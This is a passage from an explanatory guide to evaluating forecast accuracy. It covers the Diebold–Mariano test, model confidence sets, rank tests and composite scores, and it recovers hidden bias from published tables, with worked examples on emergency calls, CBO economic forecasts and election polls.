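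The results for wind are less favourable to AI. In the single-number forecasts for 2020, HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records, whichever dataset identified the records and whichever measured the errors. Selecting cases by their outcomes may still contribute to this, since the AI models did better against ERA5 when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in which both models had forecast a record. Among the AI ensembles, only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble on both scores at every horizon and every threshold up to two local standard deviations beyond the wind record, and it did so only against ERA5. Against the HRES analysis, its advantage for wind largely disappeared, while WeatherNext 2 generally kept an advantage.

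## Deciding whether one model is better than another

Model B has an MAE of 3 and Model A has an MAE of 4, but the comparison covers only ten periods, so the difference could be due to chance. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of forecasts have the same expected loss.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

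The analyst first chooses a loss, such as the absolute error, and subtracts one model's loss from the other's in every period. For A and B this gives:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Absolute error, B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference, d | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

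The mean difference, d̄, is 1.0. Next comes the variance. Forecasts h steps ahead share shocks with up to h − 1 neighbours, so the test adds the covariances between nearby differences:

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The original statistic is √T × d̄/ω, where T is the number of periods. Analysts compare it with the normal distribution.

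In short tests this rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, write as

√(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) × d̄/ω

Analysts compare the corrected statistic with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. If A and B forecast one period ahead, h is 1 and the square root is √9 = 3. The variance γ₀ is 9.6, so ω is 3.10 and the corrected statistic is 3 × 1.0/3.10, or about 0.97. The p-value is about 0.36, so B's lower MAE could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in expected loss runs from −1.3 to 3.3.

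For one-step forecasts, the corrected test is the same as an ordinary t test on the differences. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the Diebold–Mariano test as essentially a robust t-statistic.

Period 6 accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. Without it, the mean difference would be 2 and the statistic 6.9. But an analyst can't drop a period just because one model did badly in it, and ten periods are too few to tell how often B makes such an error.

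The result also depends on the loss function. With squared errors, the mean difference is −1.8, in favour of A, and the statistic is −0.13 (p = 0.90). A and C have the same loss in every period, whether errors are absolute or squared, so the statistic for comparing them is undefined (zero divided by zero).

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't mean the models are equally good. If someone has to use one of them now, and their costs are proportional to the size of the error, they still have a slight reason to choose B.

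### Negative variances and Diebold's warning

At longer horizons the estimate of ω² can be negative, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate. If the ten differences above came from forecasts five periods ahead, the formula would give ω² = −1.4. In simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight.

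Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes a two-sided test reject automatically. That produces many false positives in short tests. Harvey and colleagues recommend a newer version of the test by Coroneo and Iacone, which keeps the variance estimate positive and adjusts the critical values. It had the best combination of few false positives and high power in their simulations of forecasts more than one step ahead.

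In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold complains that much of the later literature uses the test to compare models, although he and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts. He prefers full-sample methods for comparing models because a researcher with two models has the models and all the data, whereas a company that buys forecasts from two suppliers has only the forecasts. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the test would have been much less successful if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, because such data are scarce.

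A significant result can therefore show only that one set of forecasts had a lower expected loss in conditions like those of the test, which is a narrower claim than many papers make. The same model might do worse with more training data or different settings. If one model is a special case of the other and the larger model's extra variables are useless, the two models' forecasts become almost identical as the training data grow, and the usual critical values may no longer apply.

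### Comparing maximum errors

The Diebold–Mariano test works for averages, whose random variation shrinks predictably as the number of test periods grows. A maximum absolute error comes from a single period. B's maximum is 7 higher than A's, but we can't estimate from that one difference how much the gap would vary across other sets of test periods.

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty without a formula. The analyst draws n errors at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, calculates the measure, and repeats this process thousands of times. The spread of the results approximates the uncertainty in the measure. This works well for an average of independent errors but fails for a maximum.

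The chance that a resample includes the largest error is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 65% for ten errors and falls toward 63% as the test gets longer. For Model B, about 65% of resamples would have a maximum of 12, about 32% a maximum of 3, and about 3% a maximum of 2. No resample can have a maximum above 12, although a new test could. More data don't solve the problem, because nearly two-thirds of resamples would still repeat the observed maximum.

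A practical alternative is to divide the test period into windows of equal length, take each model's maximum absolute error in each window, and compare the averages of those maxima. A Diebold–Mariano test on the window-by-window differences can then show whether the averages differ significantly. With windows of two periods, A's maxima are 5, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and B's are 2, 2, 12, 3 and 2. The averages are 4.6 for A and 4.2 for B, and the difference is far from significant (p = 0.86).

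With windows of five periods, the averages are 5 for A and 7.5 for B, so the ranking reverses. The analyst therefore has to choose a window length that suits the decision before seeing the errors. A month would suit an ambulance service that sets its spare capacity monthly. The windows also shouldn't overlap, or one bad day will count several times. A year of monthly windows therefore provides only 12 differences between the models. The average estimates the typical worst error in a month, which is more useful for many decisions than the worst error of the whole test, but it can't replace the latter where a single disaster matters.

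### Choosing among many models

Comparing 20 models in pairs takes 190 tests. If all the models were equally good, about nine or ten of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

The winning model's MAE also tends to understate its expected error. Suppose 20 equally good models have independent, unbiased normal errors with standard deviation σ, and each is tested on 100 outcomes. Each has an expected MAE of 0.80σ, but the lowest of the 20 MAEs will average about 0.69σ, or 14% less. Real models tend to have large errors on the same days, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

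Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a way to report the uncertainty about which model is best. Their procedure starts by testing whether all the models have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the worst model and tests the rest, repeating until the test no longer rejects. The remaining models form a set that contains the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

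*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses a version of the test that compares each model's average loss with the average across all models still in the set. Each difference is divided by its standard error to give a t-statistic for that model, and the test uses the largest. Another version compares models in pairs. Critical values for both can come from a bootstrap, which works because the losses are averages.

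Hansen and colleagues compare the model confidence set to a confidence interval, because it contains more models when the data are less informative. A model that forecasts poorly can therefore remain in the set if its losses vary too much for the test to rule it out. Which model is best also depends on the loss function, so a set based on absolute errors can contain a badly biased model. With only ten periods, the set would probably contain both A and B.

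The original procedure assumes one comparison at the end of a study. But companies often compare models again as new data arrive, and a model that leads early may not stay ahead. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the method to repeated comparisons, so an analyst can update the set as data come in and still control the risk of error.

Rank tests are another option, especially with many series. The analyst ranks the k models on each of N series and averages the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test treats two models as different when their average ranks differ by more than the critical difference:

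CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q depends on the number of models and the significance level.

These rank tests ignore the size of the errors. B beats A in nine of the ten periods, so treating the periods as separate series gives average ranks of 1.1 for B and 1.9 for A. The gap of 0.8 exceeds the critical difference of 0.62 at the 5% level, so B ranks significantly better, although the Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference. B is probably closer more often, but that doesn't establish that its average error is lower.

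### A ranking that reversed

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows how much a ranking of models can depend on what they forecast. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an American company whose marketplace connects businesses with technicians for on-site work. Using 67 months of the company's data, they compared its production method with up to 24 others, including six large pretrained forecasting models. The production method takes the value of work from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

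The company had 5,779 customers in this period, but only 1,887 had enough history for the test. The methods forecast six months ahead, either for each customer or for the whole market.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Measure for the ranking | WAPE | RMSSE |
| Rank of the production method | 2 | 23 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
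| Methods significantly worse | 10 | 4 |
| Errors in each significance test | 126 | 66,068 |

The two columns differ in several ways, so Islam and Mohammed checked which difference mattered. With the same 19 methods and the same eight origins, the production method was still second on the total and was 17th for individual customers. Ranking the methods on the total by RMSSE moved it up to first. Weighting customers by their volume moved it only from 23rd to 20th of 25. The reversal comes mainly from forecasting customers separately, not from the choice of methods, dates or measure.

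Individual customers' swings largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month, the total changes by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's figure changes by 32%. This makes the total easy to forecast from last year's pattern, but forecasting each customer the same way copies their irregular swings into the next year's forecast.

Islam and Mohammed also split all 5,779 customers into groups by size and forecast each group's total. By average rank among 19 methods, the production method was fifth with a single group, 12th with five groups, 14th with 25, 16th with 125 and 17th with 625. The single group is the market total. By RMSSE, the method ranked first on that total in the earlier check, which covered eight forecasts, but fifth in this test, which covered 23, so its high rank on the total is less stable than its low rank for customers.

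They argue that the number of errors in the test determines whether it finds a significant difference. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the two columns also involve different forecasts. The 66,068 errors are also far from independent, because customers share the same months. To check whether this affected the results, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences across customers for each month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better, so their advantage doesn't come from counting related errors as separate evidence.

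For large datasets they recommend critical differences in rank, which they say don't inflate with the number of series. The difference in average rank doesn't, but the threshold for significance falls as the number of series grows, because the formula divides by it. In their study the threshold was 0.37 ranks with 10,341 sets of forecasts and 0.92 with about a sixth as many. With 25 methods, a gap of 0.4 ranks can be significant and still make almost no difference to a user. The size of the difference in error is more informative than either kind of p-value.

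They then ranked the methods by their prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. They scored each interval by its width, plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it. They built every method's intervals with the same procedure, applied to that method's past errors. For customers who buy infrequently (intermittent demand), the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by single-number forecasts was only 0.02. Across all customers it was 0.39. With only 25 methods, the true correlation for the infrequent buyers could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the 0.02 doesn't establish that the rankings are unrelated.

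A repeat of the comparison on public sales data from the M5 competition, with 30,490 combinations of product and Walmart store, tested whether the results hold elsewhere. A method of the same form as Field Nation's ranked first of seven on total sales but last on individual series, where all six others were significantly better. When five pretrained models were added, it ranked second of 12 on total sales and still last on individual series. However, the ranking by single-number forecasts agreed with the ranking by intervals much better than in the original comparison, with a correlation of 0.89 overall and 0.68 on intermittent demand.

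On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are smoother, the method again fell from first of seven to last, but only one of the other six was significantly better than it. This is consistent with irregular series causing the reversal.

Islam and Mohammed disclose that they work for Field Nation, and outsiders can't check the company's private data. Their main result reflects poorly on the company's own method and also appears in public data, so the conflict of interest doesn't seem very worrying there. The conflict matters more for their evaluation of the rule the company uses to choose methods. The rule ranks the methods on a customer's earlier data, drops those whose average bias is too large, and averages the forecasts of the best three. They report that it closes 55% of the gap between always using the production method and choosing the best method with hindsight.

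The hindsight figure comes from picking the winner on the same data used to score it, so part of the remaining gap is luck that no rule could capture. The rule also does little better than a simpler policy. Using the neural network DeepAR wherever possible closes 52% of the gap, and the best method that could forecast every customer closes 54%.

They also report that their first analysis found the rule much worse than the production method. They had divided the rule's root mean squared error by a mean absolute error, but had divided the other methods' errors by a root mean squared error. The mean absolute error was smaller, so the rule's scores came out too high. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the resulting scores can look plausible.

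### Rankings that change with the measure

*A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) ranks six versions of an influenza model by six measures. The table gives some of the rankings for the height of the 2013–14 flu peak in one US region.

| Version | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE | Median percentage error | Average of all six ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
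| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.17 |

Version 4 ranks first on five of the six measures, so the choice of measure hardly affects which version comes out best. It matters more for version 2, which ranks fifth by MAE but second by median percentage error. The ranking also depends on which feature of the epidemic is being forecast. Version 4 was the best at predicting five of eight features in this region but far behind on the other three, including when cases would start to rise sharply.

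Tabataba and colleagues suggest averaging the ranks to get an overall ranking. The average depends heavily on which measures the analyst includes. Four of their six measures are percentage errors, so these make up two-thirds of the result. All six ignore the sign of the error, as the paper notes, so the average rank doesn't show whether a model forecasts too high or too low. Across all eight features and ten regions, four of the versions had average ranks between 2.58 and 2.72, too close to choose between them.

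### Adding bias to the score

Some analysts put bias directly into the score. In Foresight (2025), a journal for practising forecasters, Nicolas Vandeput describes the VN1 competition, which he organised in 2024. More than 250 individuals or teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. The score was

Σ|f − d|/Σd + |Σ(f − d)|/Σd

where f is the forecast and d is demand. The first part is the WAPE, and the second is the size of the total error as a share of total demand. For single series, dividing by average demand doesn't affect the ranking, so the score for the three invented models can simply be the MAE plus the absolute mean error. That gives 8 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Unlike the MAE, this score separates A from C, but it gives C no penalty for a bias that changes direction.

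The formula has a simpler form. If P and N are again the total sizes of the positive and negative errors, the score is

(P + N + |P − N|)/Σd = 2 × max(P, N)/Σd

The score depends only on the larger of the two totals. If a company's forecasts are too low by a total of 40 units and too high by a total of 10, the score is the same as if they were too low by 40 and never too high. The company with totals of 40 and 10 could add 30 units to its forecasts for products that nobody will buy without changing its score.

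For a single product with a constant forecast, the MAE plus the absolute mean error is lowest in a long test when the forecast is the mean, because P and N are then equal. This improves on the MAE alone, which is lowest when the forecast is the median. In the spare-part example, the combined score is 4.0 for a forecast of 0, 2.6 for the mean of 2, and 9.2 for a forecast of 6.

With several products, however, biases that cancel can improve the score. Suppose the shop also sells a product whose demand is equally likely to take any value between 10 and 30. Forecasting both means, 2 and 20, gives a total MAE of 2.6 + 5, or 7.6, and no bias. Forecasting 0 for the spare part and 22 for the other product gives a total MAE of 2.0 + 5.2, or 7.2. The biases are +2 and −2, so they cancel, and the score is lower. Using these forecasts, the shop would never stock the spare part and would usually have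 too much of the other product. To prevent this, the organiser could calculate each product's bias separately, then add up the sizes of the biases, ignoring their signs.

The winning team in VN1 scored 46.4%. The naive forecast scored 50.7%, and the participant who submitted it ranked 12th. A 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. Vandeput explains that the average included the busy end of the year, so its forecasts for January to April were too high. This kind of error counts in both parts of the score. He thinks the naive forecast would probably have done less well against the moving average a few weeks later, and he acknowledges that a test on one period is prone to luck.

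The published results give only the combined score, so readers can't tell how much of it was bias. Because the size of the mean error can't exceed the MAE, the winner's WAPE could be anywhere from 23.2% to 46.4%. Vandeput calls the score the best compromise he can think of, and it is simple to explain. Reporting its two parts separately would take no extra work and would let users apply their own weights.

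Other composite scores include the direction of change, which is different from the direction of a model's errors. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) discuss one from a competition to forecast changes in deaths from armed conflict. It combines the absolute error with a term for correctly predicting whether deaths will rise (escalation) or fall (de-escalation). A model could predict every direction correctly and still underestimate every increase.

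### What to report

Hewamalage and colleagues note that no standard for evaluating forecasts suits every situation. The following procedure at least makes it harder to hide a bias or choose a convenient measure afterwards:

1. Start from the decision. Before looking at the test errors, choose one primary measure that reflects what errors cost, along with the horizon and whether the forecasts are for individual series or their total.
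2. Include a simple benchmark, such as the naive forecast, which no model can truly beat on a random walk.
3. Report the difference between the models on the primary measure with a confidence interval, and state how many separate periods the test covers.
4. Report the mean error with its sign and a confidence interval, for each series and for any conditions that matter, such as holidays.
5. Report a measure of large errors chosen in advance, such as the 95th percentile or the average monthly maximum. Give the date and sign of the largest error too.
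6. If the test data helped to choose the winner, measure its error again on later data.

For A and B, with MAE as the primary measure and 10 as the size of error that causes trouble, the report would look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 4 | 3 |
| Mean error (95% interval) | +4 (3.4 to 4.6) | 0 (−3.2 to 3.2) |
| Errors larger than 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Largest error | +5, periods 2, 8 and 10 | +12, period 6 |

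The difference in MAE between A and B is 1.0, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.3. B is better on MAE alone, but correcting A by the average of its past errors, as in the earlier example, gives it a much lower MAE than B over periods 2 to 10. Although this second difference is large, its p-value is about 0.07, and the idea for the correction came from the same ten errors, so the corrected model needs a test on new data.

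## Reading published comparisons for hidden bias

Many published comparisons leave out the mean error. Readers can sometimes calculate its size from other figures in the same table. When a study does report it, readers still have to judge whether the record is long and varied enough to show a systematic bias.

### Emergency calls in Quebec

For each of their emergency-call models, Fass and Ziou report the MAE, the RMSE, the maximum absolute error and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the errors around their mean. They don't report the mean error. But the mean squared error is the squared mean error plus the squared spread, so

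|mean error| = √(RMSE² − spread²)

For XGBoost this is √(1335.2 − 947.4), or 19.7 calls. The table shows the formula's results for the test in which the models forecast seven days ahead using explanatory variables such as weather and population. Poisson regression is a standard model for counts, and the LSTM and MLP are neural networks.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | Spread | Implied size of mean error | Maximum absolute error | Errors above 20% |
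|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression | 23.4 | 31.0 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 129 | 5.1% |
| SARIMAX | 24.7 | 31.3 | 31.3 | no solution | 105 | 5.1% |
| TimeGPT | 24.9 | 31.5 | 31.3 | 3.2 | 107 | 5.7% |
| Seven-day average | 26.6 | 33.8 | 33.8 | no solution | 111 | 7.4% |
| XGBoost | 28.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 19.7 | 120 | 6.0% |
| LSTM | 43.7 | 52.6 | 32.3 | 41.6 | 165 | 19.4% |
| MLP | 607.2 | 630.2 | 168.9 | 607.1 | 974 | 100% |

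The LSTM's errors are almost all in one direction. Its mean error is nearly as large as its MAE, so the errors in the other direction average only about one call a day. XGBoost is also badly biased, but Poisson regression is much less so.

The maximum absolute error does not show this difference, since XGBoost's is smaller, at 120 calls against 129 for Poisson regression. The two models also have similar shares of errors above 20% of the actual number of calls. The percentages imply a test of 351 days, so XGBoost had 21 such errors and Poisson regression had 18. The gap is much wider for errors above 10%, which XGBoost made on 143 days and Poisson regression on 100. A bias of 20 calls is about 7% of a typical day's total, so it pushes many ordinary errors past 10% but few past 20%.

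The maximum error and the share of large errors can also rank models differently. TimeGPT's maximum error is 22 calls lower than Poisson regression's, but its error exceeded 20% on 20 of 351 days, two more than Poisson regression's. Fass and Ziou conclude that TimeGPT makes large relative errors more often, but a two-day difference is weak evidence for that.

If the 351 errors are treated as independent, the t statistic for the mean error is about 12 for XGBoost and 3.4 for Poisson regression. However, seven-day-ahead forecasts with overlapping periods are affected by the same shocks, which correlates their errors. If this made the variance of the mean error seven times as large, as it would for naive forecasts of a random walk, the t statistics would fall to about 4.5 and 1.3. XGBoost's bias would still be hard to attribute to chance, but chance could explain Poisson regression's.

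The spread also suggests that some models did badly because of bias. Apart from the MLP, all the models have a spread between 30.5 and 33.8, so most of the difference between XGBoost and Poisson regression comes from bias. Without its bias, even the LSTM would have a lower RMSE than the seven-day average. Fass and Ziou conclude that simple methods work better for these data, but a correction based on the 2016 validation errors might have closed much of the gap if the bias was already there in 2016.

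Without explanatory variables, Poisson regression had an implied mean error of 14.8 calls at the same horizon. Adding them cut its mean squared error by 23%, and about two-thirds of that reduction came from reducing bias.

### Limits of the recovered figures

The formula gives the size of the mean error but not its sign, which the percentage errors can help to infer. Dividing a model's MAE by its MAPE gives an average of the daily call counts, weighted towards days with larger errors. It is 304 calls for the seven-day average, 318 for XGBoost and 322 for the LSTM, so XGBoost and the LSTM made their larger errors on busier days. Forecasts that are generally too low produce this pattern. Call volumes also seem to have risen, since the average over all six years was only 273, and a model fitted to earlier years can easily forecast too low as volumes rise. XGBoost and the LSTM therefore probably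 forecast too few calls, but only the signed errors could confirm this.

The direction of the MLP's errors is clearer. Its forecasts missed by an average of 607 calls, but the busiest day on record had only 469. Unless it forecast negative numbers of calls, its forecasts were about three times too high.

Small differences between the RMSE and the spread are unreliable. For SARIMAX and the seven-day average, the published spread is slightly larger than the RMSE, which is impossible under the formula Fass and Ziou give. Their software probably divided by n − 1 instead of n. Correcting for this gives an implied mean error of about 1.0 for SARIMAX and 0.7 for the seven-day average. The MLP's implied mean error rises from 607.12 to 607.19, which exactly matches its MAE, as it should if all its errors have the same sign. TimeGPT's rises from 3.2 to 3.7, and XGBoost's changes by less than 0.1.

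SARIMAX's maximum absolute error also differs between the text and the table. It is 105 calls in the table, lower than TimeGPT's 107, but 116 in the text, which ranks TimeGPT as better on this measure. Readers can't tell which figure is right, so neither ranking is reliable.

The same method can partly show whether SARIMAX, the best model for forecasting one day ahead from past call counts alone, is biased. Its RMSE of 24.8 and spread of 24.4 imply a mean error of about five calls, a quarter of its MAE. If the daily errors are roughly independent, t is almost 4, so an error this large is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures don't show whether the model predicts too many or too few calls, so someone staffing ambulances would still need to ask Fass and Ziou.

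### Economic forecasts for the US Congress

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic forecasts for the US Congress, publishes its mean errors. The latest review, CBO (2025), compares CBO's forecasts with the administration's and with two sources of private forecasts, one of which is the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 forecasts. The figures below come from the previous edition, CBO (2023), which covers outcomes up to 2022. CBO subtracts the actual value from the forecast, so the signs here are the reverse of CBO's. Each cell gives the mean error, MAE and RMSE in percentage points.

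| Forecast | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real economic growth, two years | 0.0 / 1.0 / 1.3 | −0.3 / 1.1 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Real economic growth, five years | −0.2 / 0.8 / 1.1 | −0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 | −0.1 / 0.8 / 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate, two years | 0.0 / 0.7 / 1.0 | +0.1 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.7 / 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate, five years | +0.1 / 0.9 / 1.1 | +0.3 / 1.0 / 1.2 | +0.2 / 0.9 / 1.1 |
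| Consumer price inflation, two years | −0.1 / 0.7 / 1.1 | −0.1 / 0.8 / 1.1 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation, five years | −0.2 / 0.5 / 0.6 | −0.1 / 0.5 / 0.7 | −0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| Ten-year interest rate, two years | −0.4 / 0.7 / 0.8 | −0.3 / 0.8 / 0.9 | −0.5 / 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Ten-year interest rate, five years | −0.9 / 1.0 / 1.2 | −0.5 / 1.1 / 1.3 | −1.0 / 1.1 / 1.2 |

The clearest bias is in the five-year forecasts of the ten-year interest rate. CBO's mean error is −0.9 and its MAE is 1.0, so its forecasts were nearly always too high. The administration's mean error was about half as large, but its MAE and RMSE were slightly higher. Its errors were more balanced but also more scattered. The middle two-thirds of the errors span 1.2 points for CBO and 2.4 for the administration.

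This record contains 35 five-year forecasts, one for each year from 1984 to 2018, but only seven five-year periods that don't overlap. Treating the forecasts as independent gives CBO's mean error a t statistic of about −6.6. Allowing for the overlap in the same way as for the emergency calls reduces it to about −3. Even −3 probably overstates the evidence, because CBO attributes much of the error to a single long decline in interest rates that no forecaster fully anticipated. Interest-rate forecasts were too high during that decline, but that doesn't mean they will be too high when rates rise, so subtracting 0.9 points from every future forecast could easily make them worse.

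The administration's five-year growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.5 points. After the same allowance for overlap, t is only about −1.3, so bad luck could explain this. The comparison with CBO is firmer because it doesn't depend on how the economy turned out. When two forecasters predict the same outcomes, the difference between their mean errors is the average difference between their forecasts, so the administration forecast growth about 0.3 points higher than CBO did, on average.

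Differences in accuracy are much smaller. Across ten variables and two horizons, CBO's RMSE is lower than the administration's in 13 of 20 comparisons and equal in the other seven. In 12 of those 13, the gap is 0.1 points, and since CBO rounds to one decimal, the true gap could be close to zero. The pattern suggests that CBO is slightly more accurate, but the 20 comparisons are closely related, so they aren't 20 separate pieces of evidence. The table doesn't support a general ranking of CBO and Blue Chip.

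Blue Chip's interest-rate forecasts were about as biased as CBO's, even though each one averages about 50 forecasts. Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, and the same problem affects election polls.

### Election polls

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research has reviewed the polls after each recent presidential election. The latest review, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), measures errors in the margin, which is the Democratic candidate's lead over the Republican in percentage points. The table covers polls from the last two weeks of the campaign, with signs converted so that a negative mean error means the polls overstated the Democrats.

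| Presidential election | State polls, mean error | State polls, MAE | National polls, mean error | National polls, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +1.7 | 4.7 | +3.3 | 3.9 |
| 2004 | −1.1 | 3.3 | −1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | −0.2 | 3.5 | +0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | +1.9 | 3.2 | +3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | −3.3 | 5.7 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | −4.0 | 4.8 | −3.7 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | −2.6 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 2.6 |

In 2024, state polls had their lowest MAE since 1944, but the errors were mostly in one direction. In 2008, the MAE was higher but the mean error was close to zero.

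The 2024 review covers 611 comparisons between a poll and a result, including polls for Congress and governors. Their MAE was 3.3 points and their mean error −2.7, compared with 5.3 and −4.6 in 2020. The largest error singled out in the review was 25.6 points in one New Hampshire poll, which is evidence about that poll rather than about polling in general.

The number of elections matters more than the number of polls when testing whether polls have a lasting bias against Republicans. Polls erred in the same direction in three presidential elections in a row, which would happen a quarter of the time if the direction were random in each election. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the mean errors were close to zero, at −0.1 and +0.6.

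The choice of polls also affects the mean error. Earlier reviews put the mean error of national polls in 2000 at +1.1 points. Pasek and colleagues get +3.3 points, largely because they include all polls from the last two weeks instead of only the final poll from a limited set.

In the 2026 midterms, the polls erred in the opposite direction from 2024. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that late polls gave Democrats a lead of about 9 points in the national House vote, while the count was heading for about 14. Correcting these polls by the 2024 mean error would have lowered the forecast lead to 6.3 points and increased the error from 5 points to 7.7. Morris, whose own final poll had Democrats ahead by 12, blames most of the error on pollsters' models of who would vote.

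In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, published in *Newsweek*, Stevenson (2026) ranks five pollsters by their MAE in six close Senate races from the same election. The MAE ranges from 2.10 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. The ranking doesn't account for the direction of the errors, but Stevenson adds that every error above 5 points understated the Democrats.

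We can estimate Emerson's bias from that sentence. The ranking covers four of its polls, with large misses in Maine, Ohio and Texas. If those three misses were each above 5 points and the fourth was not, Emerson's mean error was at least 4.6 points, even if the fourth poll erred in the other direction. But four races are very few, and the pollsters didn't all cover the same ones, so the ranking may partly reflect which races were hard to poll.

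A pollster's accuracy in one election can also come from a bias that happens to offset the bias in other polls. Republican-affiliated firms had slightly smaller errors than other firms in 2024, but Pasek and colleagues found no such advantage in 2022. They suggest that these firms may publish numbers that favour Republicans in most years, which helps when other polls lean towards Democrats. Suppose a firm always reports a Democratic lead 2 points lower than other polls do. It is wrong by only 1 point when the others overstate that lead by 3, but by 7 when they understate it by 5.

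### Why more polls don't remove a shared error

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, estimated the error that polls of the same contest share. They used 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level contests between 1998 and 2014. Their model gives each contest its own bias, common to all its polls, and treats the remaining differences between polls as scatter.

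The average size of the shared bias was 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. These figures refer to a candidate's share of the two-party vote, so the errors in the margin are twice as large, at about 4.2, 4.6 and 2.4 points. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tested the model on simulated polls with no shared bias, it estimated a bias of about 0.2 points, so the method explains little of the result.

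To see what averaging does, write the error of poll i as b + uᵢ, where b is the error common to all polls of the contest and uᵢ is independent scatter with standard deviation s. The average of m polls has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/m

Averaging more polls reduces only the second part. Senate polls in the study had an RMSE of 3.7 points. If the shared biases are roughly normal across contests, about half of the mean squared error is shared, so b and s are each typically about 2.6 points. An average of ten polls then has an RMSE of 2.7 points, and an average of 100 has an RMSE of 2.6. An analyst who treated the 100 polls as independent and unbiased would give their average a margin of error of only ±0.5 points.

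Polls share errors because they miss the same hard-to-reach people, correct for this in similar ways and make similar assumptions about who will vote. Polling biases in contests for different offices in the same state are also correlated (0.39 to 0.50), so even polls of separate races don't provide fully independent evidence. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* that some final polling averages differed from preliminary counts by more than nine points.

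A shared error isn't necessarily systematic in the sense of being predictable. Over all the contests from 1998 to 2014, the errors were centred near zero, so always adding points to the same party would not have removed them. The usual size of the shared error still shows how much wider the margin of error should be. If the shared error stays constant during a campaign, it cancels out when readers measure the change in a candidate's support.

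### A checklist for reading a results table

1. Find out what the errors measure and which sign means "too low". A margin and a vote share differ by a factor of two.
2. Look for the mean error. If it's missing but the table gives the RMSE and the spread of the errors, calculate its size from them. With only the MAE, all you know is that the mean error can't be larger.
3. Compare the mean error with the MAE. If they are almost equal in size, nearly all the error is on one side.
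4. Count separate periods or elections instead of individual errors, and check whether they include different conditions, such as rising as well as falling interest rates.
5. Check whether the competing forecasts all err in the same direction. If they do, averaging them won't help much, and the best-ranked one may just lean the other way.
6. Treat the maximum as a single case. Look for its date and sign, and compare it with the share of errors above a tolerance that matters to you.
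7. Check the arithmetic. Neither the MAE nor the spread should exceed the RMSE, and the text should match the table. Ignore differences that rounding could explain.
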